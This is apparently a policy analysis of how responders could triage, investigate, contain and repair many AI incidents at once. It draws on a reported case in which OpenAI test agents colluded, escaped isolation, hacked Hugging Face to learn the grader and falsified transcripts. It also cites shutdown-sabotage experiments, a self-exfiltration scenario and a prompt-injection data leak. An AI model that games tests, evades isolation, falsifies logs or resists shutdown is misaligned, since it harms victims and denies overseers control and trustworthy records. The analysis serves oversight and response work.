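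METR gives three reasons why nobody noticed. Staff were used to odd errors during large evaluations, including warnings that an account had sent too many requests. Many of these errors were spurious, and they hid what might otherwise have been an obvious warning. METR's dashboard also didn't show all users the data on requests blocked for exceeding the limit. Finally, the developer had given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill to attract attention and no spending cap. METR has since removed some of the noisy alerts and added spending alerts where it can.

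Two months later, outsiders noticed problems before METR did. Someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, and it shut down nearly all its public services while it investigated. A few days later, it put one of those services back online without noticing that it had a bug that could expose unpublished data. An independent researcher found the bug, and METR has seen no sign that the attackers found it too.

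People caused both incidents, so the incidents aren't evidence that AI systems misbehave in this way. But an agent that quietly ran up a large bill would have produced much the same errors on the same dashboard. METR is also unusually well equipped to notice such incidents, and most companies that use agents would probably have done worse.

### How AI incidents differ from injuries

START works because the body shows a few signs of danger whatever caused the injury. A responder can see that a casualty can't breathe properly without knowing whether glass or a falling beam hit them. But serious injuries can be hard to see, and patients get worse while they wait. Armstrong and colleagues therefore call a single triage decision unreliable and want staff to repeat triage at every stage of care.

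AI responders could try a similar set of checks. They might ask whether the owner can stop the agent without help (in place of whether a casualty can walk), whether the agent is still doing harm (in place of breathing), which other systems it can reach (in place of circulation), and whether it obeys an order to stop (in place of the last check). Nobody seems to have tested such a scheme. The order to stop is the least trustworthy check, because an agent can agree to stop and then carry on. Many of the agents in METR's collection of incidents deceived someone.

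Some AI incidents also call for an equivalent of the black tag, though a less painful one. If an agent has published private records and thousands of people have copied them, an urgent response can do little to undo the damage. A smaller incident that is still spreading should often come first, but a scale that measures only the harm already done would rank it lower.

An agent that has stolen passwords can cause new incidents at other companies while the first one waits for a response, whereas injuries don't spread from one casualty to another. Responders to AI incidents therefore need to estimate how fast an incident is growing as well as how bad it is.

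Responders may also see only part of an incident. *Who Owns This Agent?* points out that the victim of an agent can see the harm but not which model or account is behind it, while the developer has records of the account but may not know about the harm. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, each company began investigating without knowing about the other's half of the case. Unlike a patient in medical triage, a serious incident can therefore be split between two queues and look moderate in each.

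Finally, people responding to AI incidents often depend on records that the agent helped to write, whereas triage staff check a casualty's pulse themselves. METR found that 7% of the transcripts it examined from the Hugging Face attack were fake, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. To rank incidents quickly at first, responders would do better to rely on evidence that the agent can't easily change, such as bills or another company's network logs.

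### What a few misranked incidents can cost

Suppose 100 incidents arrive in a week and responders can deal with 20 of them in time. Ten are serious, and each does 100 units of harm if nobody deals with it. The other 90 are minor and each do one unit. Responders first take the incidents they have ranked as serious, in random order, and use any remaining time on the rest.

| How responders sort | Serious incidents left, on average | Total harm |
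|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | 0 | 80 |
| 2 serious ranked as minor, 9 minor ranked as serious | 1.9 | 271 |
| 2 serious ranked as minor, 27 minor ranked as serious | 5.4 | 617 |
| Not at all | 8 | 872 |

In the second row, responders rank 89 of the 100 incidents correctly, which is better than people usually do with START. But the two serious incidents that they rank as minor cause about 71% of all the harm. The nine minor incidents that they rank as serious cause hardly any harm, because responders have time for all 17 incidents ranked as serious.

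In the third row, the serious pile grows to 35 incidents, and responders can reach only 20 of them. They now miss three or four serious incidents that they had ranked correctly, and these do more harm than the two they ranked wrongly. Overtriage becomes dangerous in this example once more than 12 minor incidents join the serious pile. The example fits Frykberg's warning above that number, and below it fits the view of Hupert and colleagues that capacity matters more.

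Rechecking the low-ranked incidents could prevent a lot of harm. In the second row, suppose a quick check takes 2% as much work as fully handling an incident. Checking all 83 low-ranked incidents would then use less than two of the three places left over. If the checks found one of the two misranked incidents, responders could deal with it, and total harm would fall from 271 to about 181.

The example gives each incident a fixed amount of harm, but some incidents grow. An incident that does one unit of harm today and doubles every day will reach 128 units in a week, more than all 90 minor incidents together. It looks the same as the minor ones on the first day, but a second check the next day could show that it had doubled.

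## Finding out what happened

Once responders have decided which incidents come first, someone has to work out what each AI system did and why. The best evidence of how much work that takes comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, although that was one large, coordinated attack rather than several independent failures.

### The attack and its discovery

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. Some tasks turned out to be impossible, and the agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They left messages for one another in a shared store of software packages, found a way onto the internet, and used exposed credentials and software flaws to get into Hugging Face's systems. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation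 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The main purpose of the attack seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents set up the main message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
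| 19 July | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert |
| 20 July | The two companies connect their cases |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 29 July | OpenAI and METR agree on an outside inquiry |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |

The companies took nine days from the start of the break-in to connect their cases, and the public waited 46 days for a detailed account. OpenAI's technical report describes how the companies made the connection. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. The alert two days later at first showed no link to Hugging Face. Then OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because its attacker had taken them.

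### What the outside inquiry took

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, carried out the outside inquiry. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and examined about 1,300 transcripts, each recording the actions and reasoning of one agent.

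Most of the transcripts were far too long for people to read. Many ran to several million tokens. Even if each had run to only a million, or roughly 750,000 words, one person reading full-time would have needed more than 30 years to read them. The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells to the public, do most of the reading. OpenAI provided the computing, worth about $400,000, for free.

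Three people spent six days on site, which is 18 staff days. They also wrote and revised several drafts between visits, and four weeks passed between the agreement and publication. If all three worked on it full-time throughout, the inquiry took about 60 staff days. At eight hours a day, the inquiry therefore took between 144 and 480 hours. In the invented example of a million agents, each incident took 200 hours in total, including containment and repair.

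The outside inquiry was also only a small part of the work. OpenAI describes a company-wide response, with help from outside lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike. Hugging Face investigated separately, and JFrog, which makes the package store that the agents exploited, had to reproduce the flaws and check the repairs. None of these companies has published its staff hours, but together they probably spent many times as long as METR.

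Official inquiries add to the work. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general and the attorneys general of four individual states. All of these bodies may ask the same few engineers for records and interviews.

### What the inquiry left open

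OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July, although agents had been using improvised message boards since May and continued to attack OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and how they reasoned. They excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and how well the company responded.

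Nguyen and colleagues argue that an investigation of model behaviour can help a company defend itself if it ignores the test environment and management's decisions. METR's inquiry was open to that criticism, though OpenAI's own report covers some of what it left out. For example, OpenAI found that one of the training runs behind the main model had rewarded attempts to get around technical limits, and that such attempts became more common as training went on. Outsiders cannot check this finding without the training records.

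The investigators couldn't run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. They could read what it had done, but they couldn't test whether it would do the same in slightly different circumstances.

The other 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the investigators were relying on a model that had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed no deliberate lies in the model's analysis but wasn't confident that it would have detected them.

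The records were imperfect too. Agents had falsified parts of 7% of the transcripts, making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests of the technique, and more skilful falsification would have been harder to find.

Before their third visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. They learned only on that visit that agents had successfully falsified records, and they would have missed this if they had stopped after the two days they originally planned. Overloaded investigators would often have to stop that early.

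OpenAI could also have refused an outside inquiry. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, notes that California officials thought the incident fell below the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI did notify the EU, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. GovAI wants governments to require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses.

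### How many inquiries a small team could complete

Suppose a country has 12 outside investigators working in teams of three. Each investigator works 220 days a year, which makes 2,640 staff days. They have no other duties, and developers always cooperate.

| Work per inquiry | Staff days | Inquiries a year | Computing cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only METR's days on site | 18 | 147 | $59 million |
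| Four weeks' full-time work by three people | 60 | 44 | $18 million |
| Twice the work and computing, to cover some of the excluded questions | 120 | 22 | $18 million |

The middle row is probably the most realistic for an incident of this size. At that pace the country could complete less than one inquiry a week. Most AI incidents involve one agent rather than 1,200 and should take far less work. On the other hand, the developer was unusually helpful to METR. It increased METR's computing allowance tenfold and gathered new data when asked.

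The 12 investigators could not complete 44 inquiries a year without long delays. If the four teams were busy 90% of the time, they would complete about 40 a year, and the Erlang C formula gives a mean wait of nearly eight weeks before an inquiry could start. About half of the incidents would wait more than 30 days, and some of the evidence might be gone by then.

### The records investigators need

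Ezell and colleagues list three kinds of information that investigators need. Activity logs record everything that went into and came out of the system, including the user's request, any web pages it read, its reasoning and its actions. System documentation shows how the developer trained the model and what changed in each version, and investigators may also need access to the model to rerun the incident. Information about tools covers what the agent could do with each one, how it got access, and what state the tool was in before and after.

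Different records reveal different causes. A log of the web pages an agent visited can show that hidden instructions diverted it, but not why the model obeyed them. To learn that, investigators may need the model's reasoning and the developer's notes on training. The reasoning is imperfect evidence, since models don't always write down what led to their decisions.

For example, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot let an email extract private data. Public notices described what could happen, but Ezell and colleagues could only suggest why Copilot complied. To establish the cause, they would have needed the email, Copilot's intermediate steps and output, and a history of Microsoft's defences. Without these, nobody outside the company could judge whether the repair was adequate.

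Developers don't keep all of these records for long. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its rules. Some business customers have agreements under which the developer normally stores nothing. A developer can preserve the records if it knows about an incident. But if a victim's report waits six weeks in a queue before anyone identifies the developer, the records may already be gone.

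A backlog can leave investigators unable to solve incidents they could have solved earlier, because logs may be deleted before they ask for them. Responders could prevent much of this loss with little work by asking every developer named in a report, on the first day, to preserve its logs, but this works only if the victim knows which developer to name.

### Tracing an agent to its owner

*Who Owns This Agent?* calls the problem of finding out who deployed an agent "agent attribution". Investigators follow platform records, server logs and payments from company to company. Little of this work helps with the next incident, because that one may involve a different platform, developer and customer.

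The Hugging Face case should have been among the easiest to trace, because OpenAI had trained the models, was running the agents and held the logs. The companies still needed matching credentials to realise they were investigating the same attack. If the agents had belonged to one of OpenAI's customers, at least one more company would have had to search its records.

Without attribution, it is also hard to decide who was at fault. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, points out that nobody can assess whether a person was negligent until they know who sent the agent. The name an agent gives itself doesn't show who sent it. Even if an intruder that calls itself Claude is running on Anthropic's model, someone other than Anthropic may have told it to break in.

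*Who Owns This Agent?* proposes a quicker method. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts a distinctive marker where the agent will read it, such as an unusual reference code in a reply to one of its messages. It then asks the company that hosts the model to search its logs for that code within a narrow period. The account that sent the code to the model belongs to whoever is running the agent. If the owner might filter out codes, the authorised body can instead use a distinctive combination of topic and style, which the agent can't ignore without failing at its task.

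In tests, simple codes identified the right session nearly every time when the owner wasn't trying to hide. A log search could then replace weeks of correspondence. But the method works only if the agent is still active and reading new material, and if the hosting company keeps logs and cooperates. It also can't trace agents whose owners run the model on their own machines. Some of the people with the most to hide do this, so the hardest cases would still need a full investigation.

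### How accident investigators limit their work

Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reported that experts called in September 2026 for a new US federal agency to investigate AI incidents. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) shows what a permanent investigator can handle. By law it investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and major accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) lists a staff of 416 in September 2025, an annual budget of about $145 million, and more than 1,300 new domestic cases a year, plus about 450 abroad.

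The NTSB copes with this caseload by investigating most accidents briefly. In the year to September 2025, its aviation office issued 1,182 reports that only determined the cause of an accident, and six that identified wider safety problems and made recommendations. A single investigator often handles an accident involving a private or training flight, while a large airline accident gets a team with specialists in engines, weather, human performance and other subjects.

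NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Classification* explains that many accidents have similar causes and may teach investigators nothing new, so detailed work on them may not be justified when resources are limited. Class 1 is for very significant accidents, and Class 4 is for simple ones. Class 4 reports should be ready within six months, according to NAAA's *NTSB Investigation Process*, a guide for agricultural pilots. Investigators can change an accident's class if they discover a more serious safety problem.

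The aviation office had the equivalent of 118 full-time staff and spent about $40 million that year, or about 22 staff days and $33,000 per report. The $33,000 is about a twelfth of the cost of METR's computing alone. These figures include editors, managers and help with foreign accidents, but not the separate laboratories. At 22 staff days per inquiry, the 12 AI investigators could complete 120 inquiries a year instead of 44.

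Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted 319 incidents reported on X in one month of early 2026. Even at 22 staff days each, investigating that many each month would take about 380 investigators, nearly as many people as the NTSB employs. Most of the incidents were too minor to deserve an inquiry, but someone would have to decide which ones did.

Even shallow investigations can be slow. In March 2025 the NTSB had almost 1,250 active domestic investigations. If it opens about 1,300 a year and the total stays steady, each remains open for just under a year on average. The report on the panel that blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024 took nearly 18 months. Wreckage can be stored in a hangar for that long, but the NTSB's pace would be much too slow for an AI model that millions of people are still using.

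Rationing also leads to some questionable choices. *Fly By*, a journalistic investigation from the Arnolt Center, analyzed NTSB records and found that the agency had left work at the scene to others in roughly one in five fatal crashes. The factors in the NTSB's internal guidance on when to travel include expected media coverage and whether a celebrity was on board. An agency investigating AI failures under pressure might spend its time on a case with a famous victim and write only a brief report on a more informative one.

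A new AI agency would lack the NTSB's subpoena power and its experience. The NTSB has investigated about 153,000 aviation accidents and incidents since 1967, so its staff have a good idea of which causes are familiar. Nobody has comparable experience with AI agents, so an AI agency would at first have to investigate some apparently minor incidents in depth to learn which kinds it can safely treat briefly.

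### When one finding can close many cases

The NTSB reviewed its completed investigations of landing-gear failures on Cessna 210 and 210B aircraft and found that certain parts could crack from fatigue. It then made recommendations covering all aircraft of those types. The review came too late to save work on the original investigations, but it could help prevent future failures.

With AI, the savings could come sooner. Suppose a faulty update causes 20 incidents. Investigating each one in full would take 1,200 staff days, almost half of what the 12 investigators work in a year. If they investigated one in full and spent two days on each of the others, checking whether it had the same cause, they would need only 98 staff days.

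The Hugging Face case produced a finding of this sort. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The unsolved tasks therefore help explain the behaviour of hundreds of agents, without a separate investigation of each one. They are only part of the explanation, because agents also persuaded one another to join in.

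The two-day check matters because incidents that look alike can have different causes. Ezell and colleagues mention two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle. The injuries were similar, but one accident happened after the vehicle braked unexpectedly and the other after it misidentified a stop sign. Fixing one fault would have left the other in place. For AI agents, investigators should at least confirm that each incident involved the faulty version and began after its release. Rerunning the task on the old and new versions would give better evidence, if the developer allows it.

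### Recognising a common cause in time

These savings depend on someone noticing the connection while the cases are still open. OpenAI had several chances to notice it before the attack on Hugging Face. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to agents using the package store in the same way, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the store had crashed, responders found that someone had taken control of it, and they rebuilt it. The test resumed two days later.

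Each time, staff dealt with the immediate problem, but the leaders responsible for incident response still hadn't understood that agents were communicating, or why it mattered. OpenAI now accepts that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. This happened inside one company, where everyone could in principle see the same records. Separate companies would find it much harder to work out what had happened.

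A shared model is weak evidence that two incidents are linked, though it is the most obvious clue, because a few models are so widely used. Suppose three models run 50%, 30% and 20% of all agents. Two unrelated incidents will then involve the same model 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). If investigators first put the chance of a link at 10%, finding the same model in both incidents should raise it only to about 23%, even if linked incidents always share a model. It would be better evidence if both involved a version released three days earlier, and finding the same stolen credential in both would almost settle the question.

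Investigators can also waste time on connections that don't exist, as with the bank and Outlook outages of November 2026. The number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of incidents. Twenty open incidents make 190 pairs, and 100 make 4,950. Nobody can compare that many by hand, but a computer could search for matches if the reports were all in one place and each recorded the exact model version, the tools involved and the time. Ezell and colleagues recommend recording the model version and the tools.

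It could be worth assigning people to compare incidents even when there is a backlog. If one of the four teams did only this, the country would complete 11 fewer full inquiries a year. But recognising a common cause behind 20 incidents that would otherwise each get a full inquiry would save the work of 18 inquiries.

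## Stopping the system and repairing the damage

One action can sometimes stop thousands of AI systems, so a surge of incidents won't necessarily overwhelm the people who stop them. Repairing the damage usually takes longer, because agents may have deleted files at one company and leaked passwords at another, and someone has to deal with each case.

### Ways to stop an AI system

An AI agent consists of a model, which decides what to do, and ordinary software, which carries out the decisions. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sends an email. The model only produces a request, and the software that has access to the email account sends it. Responders can therefore cut off the model, the software, or the accounts and machines it uses.

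The times in the table are rough estimates for responders who already know what to stop and have permission to stop it.

| Measure | Who can take it | Likely time | Does the work grow with the number of incidents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause a model at its provider | the provider | minutes to hours | no, one action covers every customer |
| Revoke an agent's credentials (its passwords and digital keys) | whoever issued them | seconds to hours | usually |
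| Return to an earlier version | the provider, or each operator who runs a copy | minutes to days | only if there are many separate copies |
| Isolate machines | their owner or a cloud company | minutes to hours | usually, though one action can cut off a whole network |
| Withdraw a product | the company that sells it | hours online, weeks if users have installed it | only if users have installed it |

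Providers can also act against a single customer. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the controls that large providers offered in May 2026, such as limits on how many requests a customer can send. Two of the three providers it examined most closely had some way to suspend a running deployment, but the paper judged this control adequate in only two of the nine adversarial situations where it applied.

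Revoking an agent's credentials is harder when it has started sub-agents (helper agents), because each may need a separate intervention. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes deriving every sub-agent's credentials from those of the main agent, so that revoking one credential invalidates them all. Stopping an agent with 50 sub-agents would then take one action instead of 51. This would not help with credentials the agent had stolen, because only the victim can cancel those. Hugging Face, for example, had to replace its stolen credentials in July 2026.

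Returning to an earlier version works only if an update introduced the fault, as happened when GPT-4o began flattering its users. Isolating a machine works for any fault, but it also stops unrelated work on that machine.

Stopping an agent doesn't cancel the tasks it has already scheduled or the instructions it has already sent to other systems. Responders have to find and cancel these one at a time.

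Some models also resist being shut down. Perez cites experiments in which certain models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, although a test with more realistic situations found resistance in only about 16%. Agents can also obey the wrong person. One shut itself down and deleted its files on the orders of a stranger who had changed his display name to match its owner's. Responders therefore need controls that the agent can't alter and strangers can't use.

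### Who has stopped AI systems so far

Perez studied 1,213 incidents from the AI Incident Database and found that nothing interrupted the system in 972 of them, or about 80%. Companies withdrew or suspended their own systems in 76 of the other 241. Government agencies stopped the system in 58, courts in 41, and platforms or cloud companies in 34. Automatic cut-offs inside the system, the closest thing to a "kill switch", stopped it in only 32.

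In 340 of the 972 cases, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. In another 506, the technical means existed but nobody had clear authority to use them or to make someone else use them. The technology was missing in only 126.

These figures have limitations. Many harms were over before anyone could react, as when a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping mall, so the figures don't mean that 80% of the systems carried on doing harm. Two language models classified the incidents, and Perez settled their disagreements. The models agreed about 80% of the time on what had stopped a system, but only about 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. The database also contains few incidents involving agents.

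Still, people and institutions stopped far more systems than automatic switches did. If that remains true, the speed of containment will depend mostly on how quickly someone with authority can review a case and decide what to do, and that person can handle only a limited number of cases a day.

### Hosted models and copied models

A provider that runs a model on its own computers can pause it for everyone. It can't do this with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

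Suppose 5,000 organisations use a model with a dangerous flaw. If one provider hosts it, that provider can stop all 5,000 deployments at once. If each organisation runs its own copy, 5,000 operators have to hear about the flaw, believe the warning and act on it. Even if 90% of them did so within a week, 500 copies would still be running. Cloud companies could speed this up by stopping all the copies on their machines, but they may not know which customers run the model. Somani and colleagues note that people can use and modify open models with little oversight, which also makes incidents harder to detect.

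A faulty update reaches separate copies of an open-weight model gradually, because operators install it at different times or not at all, and anyone who kept the old file can go back to it. A mistaken shutdown also can't disable every copy at once. An update is therefore less likely to cause a sudden surge of failures, but the copies are much harder to stop if the flaw was there from the beginning.

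### The CrowdStrike failure

On 19 July 2024, the security firm CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that run its software. The update supplied 21 pieces of data where the software expected 20, and the mismatch crashed the computers. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the update passed the company's checks because of a bug in the program that runs them.

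CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, before most people in the United States woke up, and computers that connected later were unaffected. But about 8.5 million computers had already crashed, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to hospitals, airlines and banks. CBS News' *CrowdStrike says more than 97% of Windows sensors are back online* reports that Parametrix, an insurance services company, estimated the failure would cost Fortune 500 companies more than $5 billion.

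Computers were repaired by hand at first, and CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) dates the first automated repair methods to 22 July, three days after the crash. By 24 July, the number of Windows sensors (copies of the company's software on customers' computers) online was more than 97% of the number before the update. By 29 July it was about 99%, which is within normal weekly variation. These percentages include sensors on computers that never crashed, so the share of crashed computers back in use on 24 July could have been well below 97%.

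Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, used internet scans to look for disrupted services at 2,232 American hospitals and found them at 759. The affected services included systems for viewing medical images and patient records. Of the services whose recovery they timed, 58.1% were back within six hours, but 7.8% were out for more than 48 hours.

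Tully and colleagues write that the repair required direct access to each computer, but some recovered more easily. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* (Dennis, Evans and colleagues, 2025) describes ECU Health, a group of nine North Carolina hospitals that recorded 8,647 crashes. Restarting fixed most of the machines, because they could then download the corrected file. Technicians had to visit the other 729, start each in a restricted mode, sometimes enter an encryption key, and delete the faulty file. The group closed its main command centre about 30 hours after the first crashes.

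If 8.4% of all 8.5 million computers needed a visit, as at ECU Health, technicians had to visit roughly 700,000. At half an hour each, that is about 350,000 hours, or 175 years of full-time work, whereas containment took 78 minutes. One hospital group may not be typical, but even if the share was much lower, repair would still have been a far larger job than containment.

This work was manageable because the failure had a single cause, so everyone could follow the same instructions, and because the affected organisations had their own technicians, who could work at the same time. The number of people available therefore grew with the number of organisations affected.

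Independent AI failures could not all be repaired with the same instructions. If a different fault had affected each of ECU Health's 729 computers, and each fault had taken eight hours to diagnose and repair, the work would have grown from about 365 hours to more than 5,800. If only the developer's engineers could repair a model, the victims' own technicians could give only limited help.

Some damage by AI agents would also be harder to reverse than a crash. In Perez's example, an agent sells a customer's investments before the customer can react. Buying them back may be slow and expensive, even if the agent stopped within seconds.

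### Whether existing plans cover several incidents at once

Gruetzemacher divides losses of control over AI into those in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" and those in which it would be "impossible". Responders need plans for the first kind. No response would work for the second, so he recommends precautions to prevent it, such as hardware that stops robots unless people regularly renew their permission to operate.

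He sorts the measures for the extremely costly cases into three classes. Class 0 affects at most a single facility, such as one data centre. Class 1 restricts important infrastructure, for instance by disconnecting parts of the internet or shutting down groups of data centres. Class 2 shuts down power or industrial production and could cut off food, water and medical care for billions of people. He generally wants governments to use a measure only when the incident threatens about as much damage as the measure would cause.

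The framework covers swarms of agents that copy themselves and cascades in which AI systems trigger one another, but it has no plan for unrelated incidents that happen at the same time. If 20 companies each needed a Class 0 response on the same day, each response might be reasonable on its own, but all 20 could require the same few engineers. Moving up to Class 1 could stop all 20 at once, but it would also disconnect many systems that were working properly.

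Two of Gruetzemacher's ideas are nevertheless useful for thinking about saturation. The first is the automatic circuit breaker. A thousand breakers can trip in the same minute without any staff, so containment would not have to wait for responders. The second does require staff. He recommends restarting systems in a limited "safe mode" until someone has confirmed that the threat is gone. If 100 breakers trip in a week and responders can check 20 systems a week, some owners will wait five weeks for full service. This backlog is usually better than leaving 80 misbehaving agents running.

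The other is the "self-exfiltration window", a brief period after a very capable system has escaped control but before it has spread to enough machines to survive a shutdown. Responders busy with other incidents could miss this window, and an extremely damaging incident might then become irreversible within days. No AI system is known to have escaped and spread in this way, but it is the most serious possible consequence of delayed containment.

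Somani and colleagues, writing for the research institute RAND, focus on preparation. They warn that firewalls and other conventional security tools may not be enough to contain an AI system, and that containment could fail if the system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. They recommend fast, flexible containment measures, clear escalation procedures and regular exercises. Their summary of these recommendations does not mention several incidents happening at once. An inexpensive first step would be to run exercises for two unrelated scenarios on the same day and see which people both teams try to call.

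### Switching off a widely used model

One objection to this threat is that people could simply turn the models off. A provider can pause a model without diagnosing the thousand incidents it caused, and a few companies run most of the leading models. On this view, responders can be overwhelmed only if somebody chooses to leave the systems running.

A provider can withdraw a model quickly, as Anthropic did in June 2026. On 12 June, the US government ordered it to cut off foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after someone demonstrated a way around the safeguards. Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down, according to an Axios report that Perez cites. It couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages and finished on 1 July, 19 days after the order, once it had trained a filter that blocked the method.

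Anthropic said the method was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm from it. Whoever was right, the shutdown affected far more people than the order targeted. It also took Mythos 5 away from the security teams and infrastructure companies Anthropic had reserved it for. The disruption was probably mild compared with that of a general shutdown, because other models were still available and Fable had been public for only three days, so few services could have come to depend on it.

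Once companies have used a model for a year, it would be much harder to replace. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in critical infrastructure, recommends that operators restrict what AI systems can do and keep a safe alternative ready. An operator that has done this can tolerate a shutdown, but one that has replaced its staff or forgotten the manual procedure may not.

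A shutdown can also create more cases than it stops. Suppose 100,000 organisations depend on a model and 40 of them have incidents. Pausing the model contains all 40. But if one organisation in 1,000 then needs outside help to keep running, responders get 100 new calls. Many of these calls would go to ordinary IT staff rather than AI specialists, so the two workloads would only partly fall on the same people.

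Shutting down a model could also take away a tool that responders use. METR's investigators, for example, relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records of the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI had switched that model off for everyone because of its part in the attack, the investigators would have had to find another one.

Some systems are also dangerous to stop abruptly. Perez compares them to a chemical plant, where operators have to lower heat and pressure in the right order because cutting the power could cause an explosion. If an AI system were controlling such a process, its owner would have to hand control to people or to simpler software before shutting it down. Providers usually can't tell which of their customers would need to do this.

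An automatic shutdown would save time but add false alarms. Suppose the trigger has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each day, and a real emergency occurs once in 20 years. In that time, the trigger would cause about seven false shutdowns and one justified one. It would be worthwhile if the justified shutdown prevented more than about eight times as much harm as each shutdown caused. That is plausible if the emergency were a catastrophe, but not if it were a few hundred minor incidents. For similar reasons, Gruetzemacher considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for Class 2 measures.

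The objection is therefore partly right. For hosted models, a provider that is willing to accept the consequences of a shutdown can always keep containment from being overwhelmed, which makes the worst outcomes less likely. But a shutdown doesn't stop copies that other people run, secure passwords that agents have already leaked, or restore files they have deleted.

Providers also have options between stopping the system for one customer and stopping it for everyone. They could withdraw only the newest version, limit how fast agents can act, or stop agents from changing files while still letting them read and answer questions. If most of the incidents in a surge involved agents changing things without permission, blocking changes would contain them and leave many services working. Nobody would have to diagnose each incident, but somebody would still have to notice what the incidents have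 in common and accept responsibility for the customers whose work stops.

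## Getting decisions from governments

If a provider won't take responsibility for switching off a model that thousands of organisations depend on, a government may have to decide instead. It can do so only if officials have read the incident reports, leaders have time to think about them, and somebody has the legal authority to act. Many incidents at once could prevent any of these.

### Who reads the reports

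In California, developers of the most capable AI models report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The governor's budget for 2026–27 gives the office 1,914 positions, according to the California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2026), but these cover work ranging from public safety communications to disaster recovery. The AI incident reports go to the office's cybersecurity centre. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center Expenditures and Activities* lists capacity for incident response and intelligence analysis among the centre's remaining gaps, both for ordinary demand and for surges.

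Nobody outside Cal OES seems to know how many AI reports it has received. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, whether any had arrived. According to a transcript from CalMatters, he replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and gave no number. The office was still writing its procedures for responding to a serious report, seven months after the law, SB 53, took effect. Its first public summary is due on 1 January 2027.

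New York has a new office for the same job, called DIGIT. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported on 21 September that the office had just hired its first full-time employee. The office opened a registration portal for developers on 10 November, and companies don't have to send it incident reports until January 2027. The state's attorney general has since announced a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026).

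The larger public bodies have more people, but few of them are there to read reports. In 2025 the European Commission said its AI Office had more than 125 staff, and Britain's AI Security Institute said it had over 100 technical staff. Those figures are more than a year old and include lawyers, policy specialists and researchers. Britain and the United States set up their AI institutes mainly to test models, not to process mandatory reports.

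Cal OES is already slow with some of its other paperwork. It has to report on what went well and badly after each major disaster, and according to an analysis for the California Legislature, 23 of these reports are unfinished, the oldest dating from 2017. The report on the 2018 Camp Fire appeared about seven years after the fire, going by LAist's dates. The backlog suggests that a legal duty to produce something doesn't by itself provide the staff to do it, though the office would presumably be faster with AI reports, because reading about an AI system that may still be running is more urgent than reviewing a disaster that is over.

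### When many reports come due together

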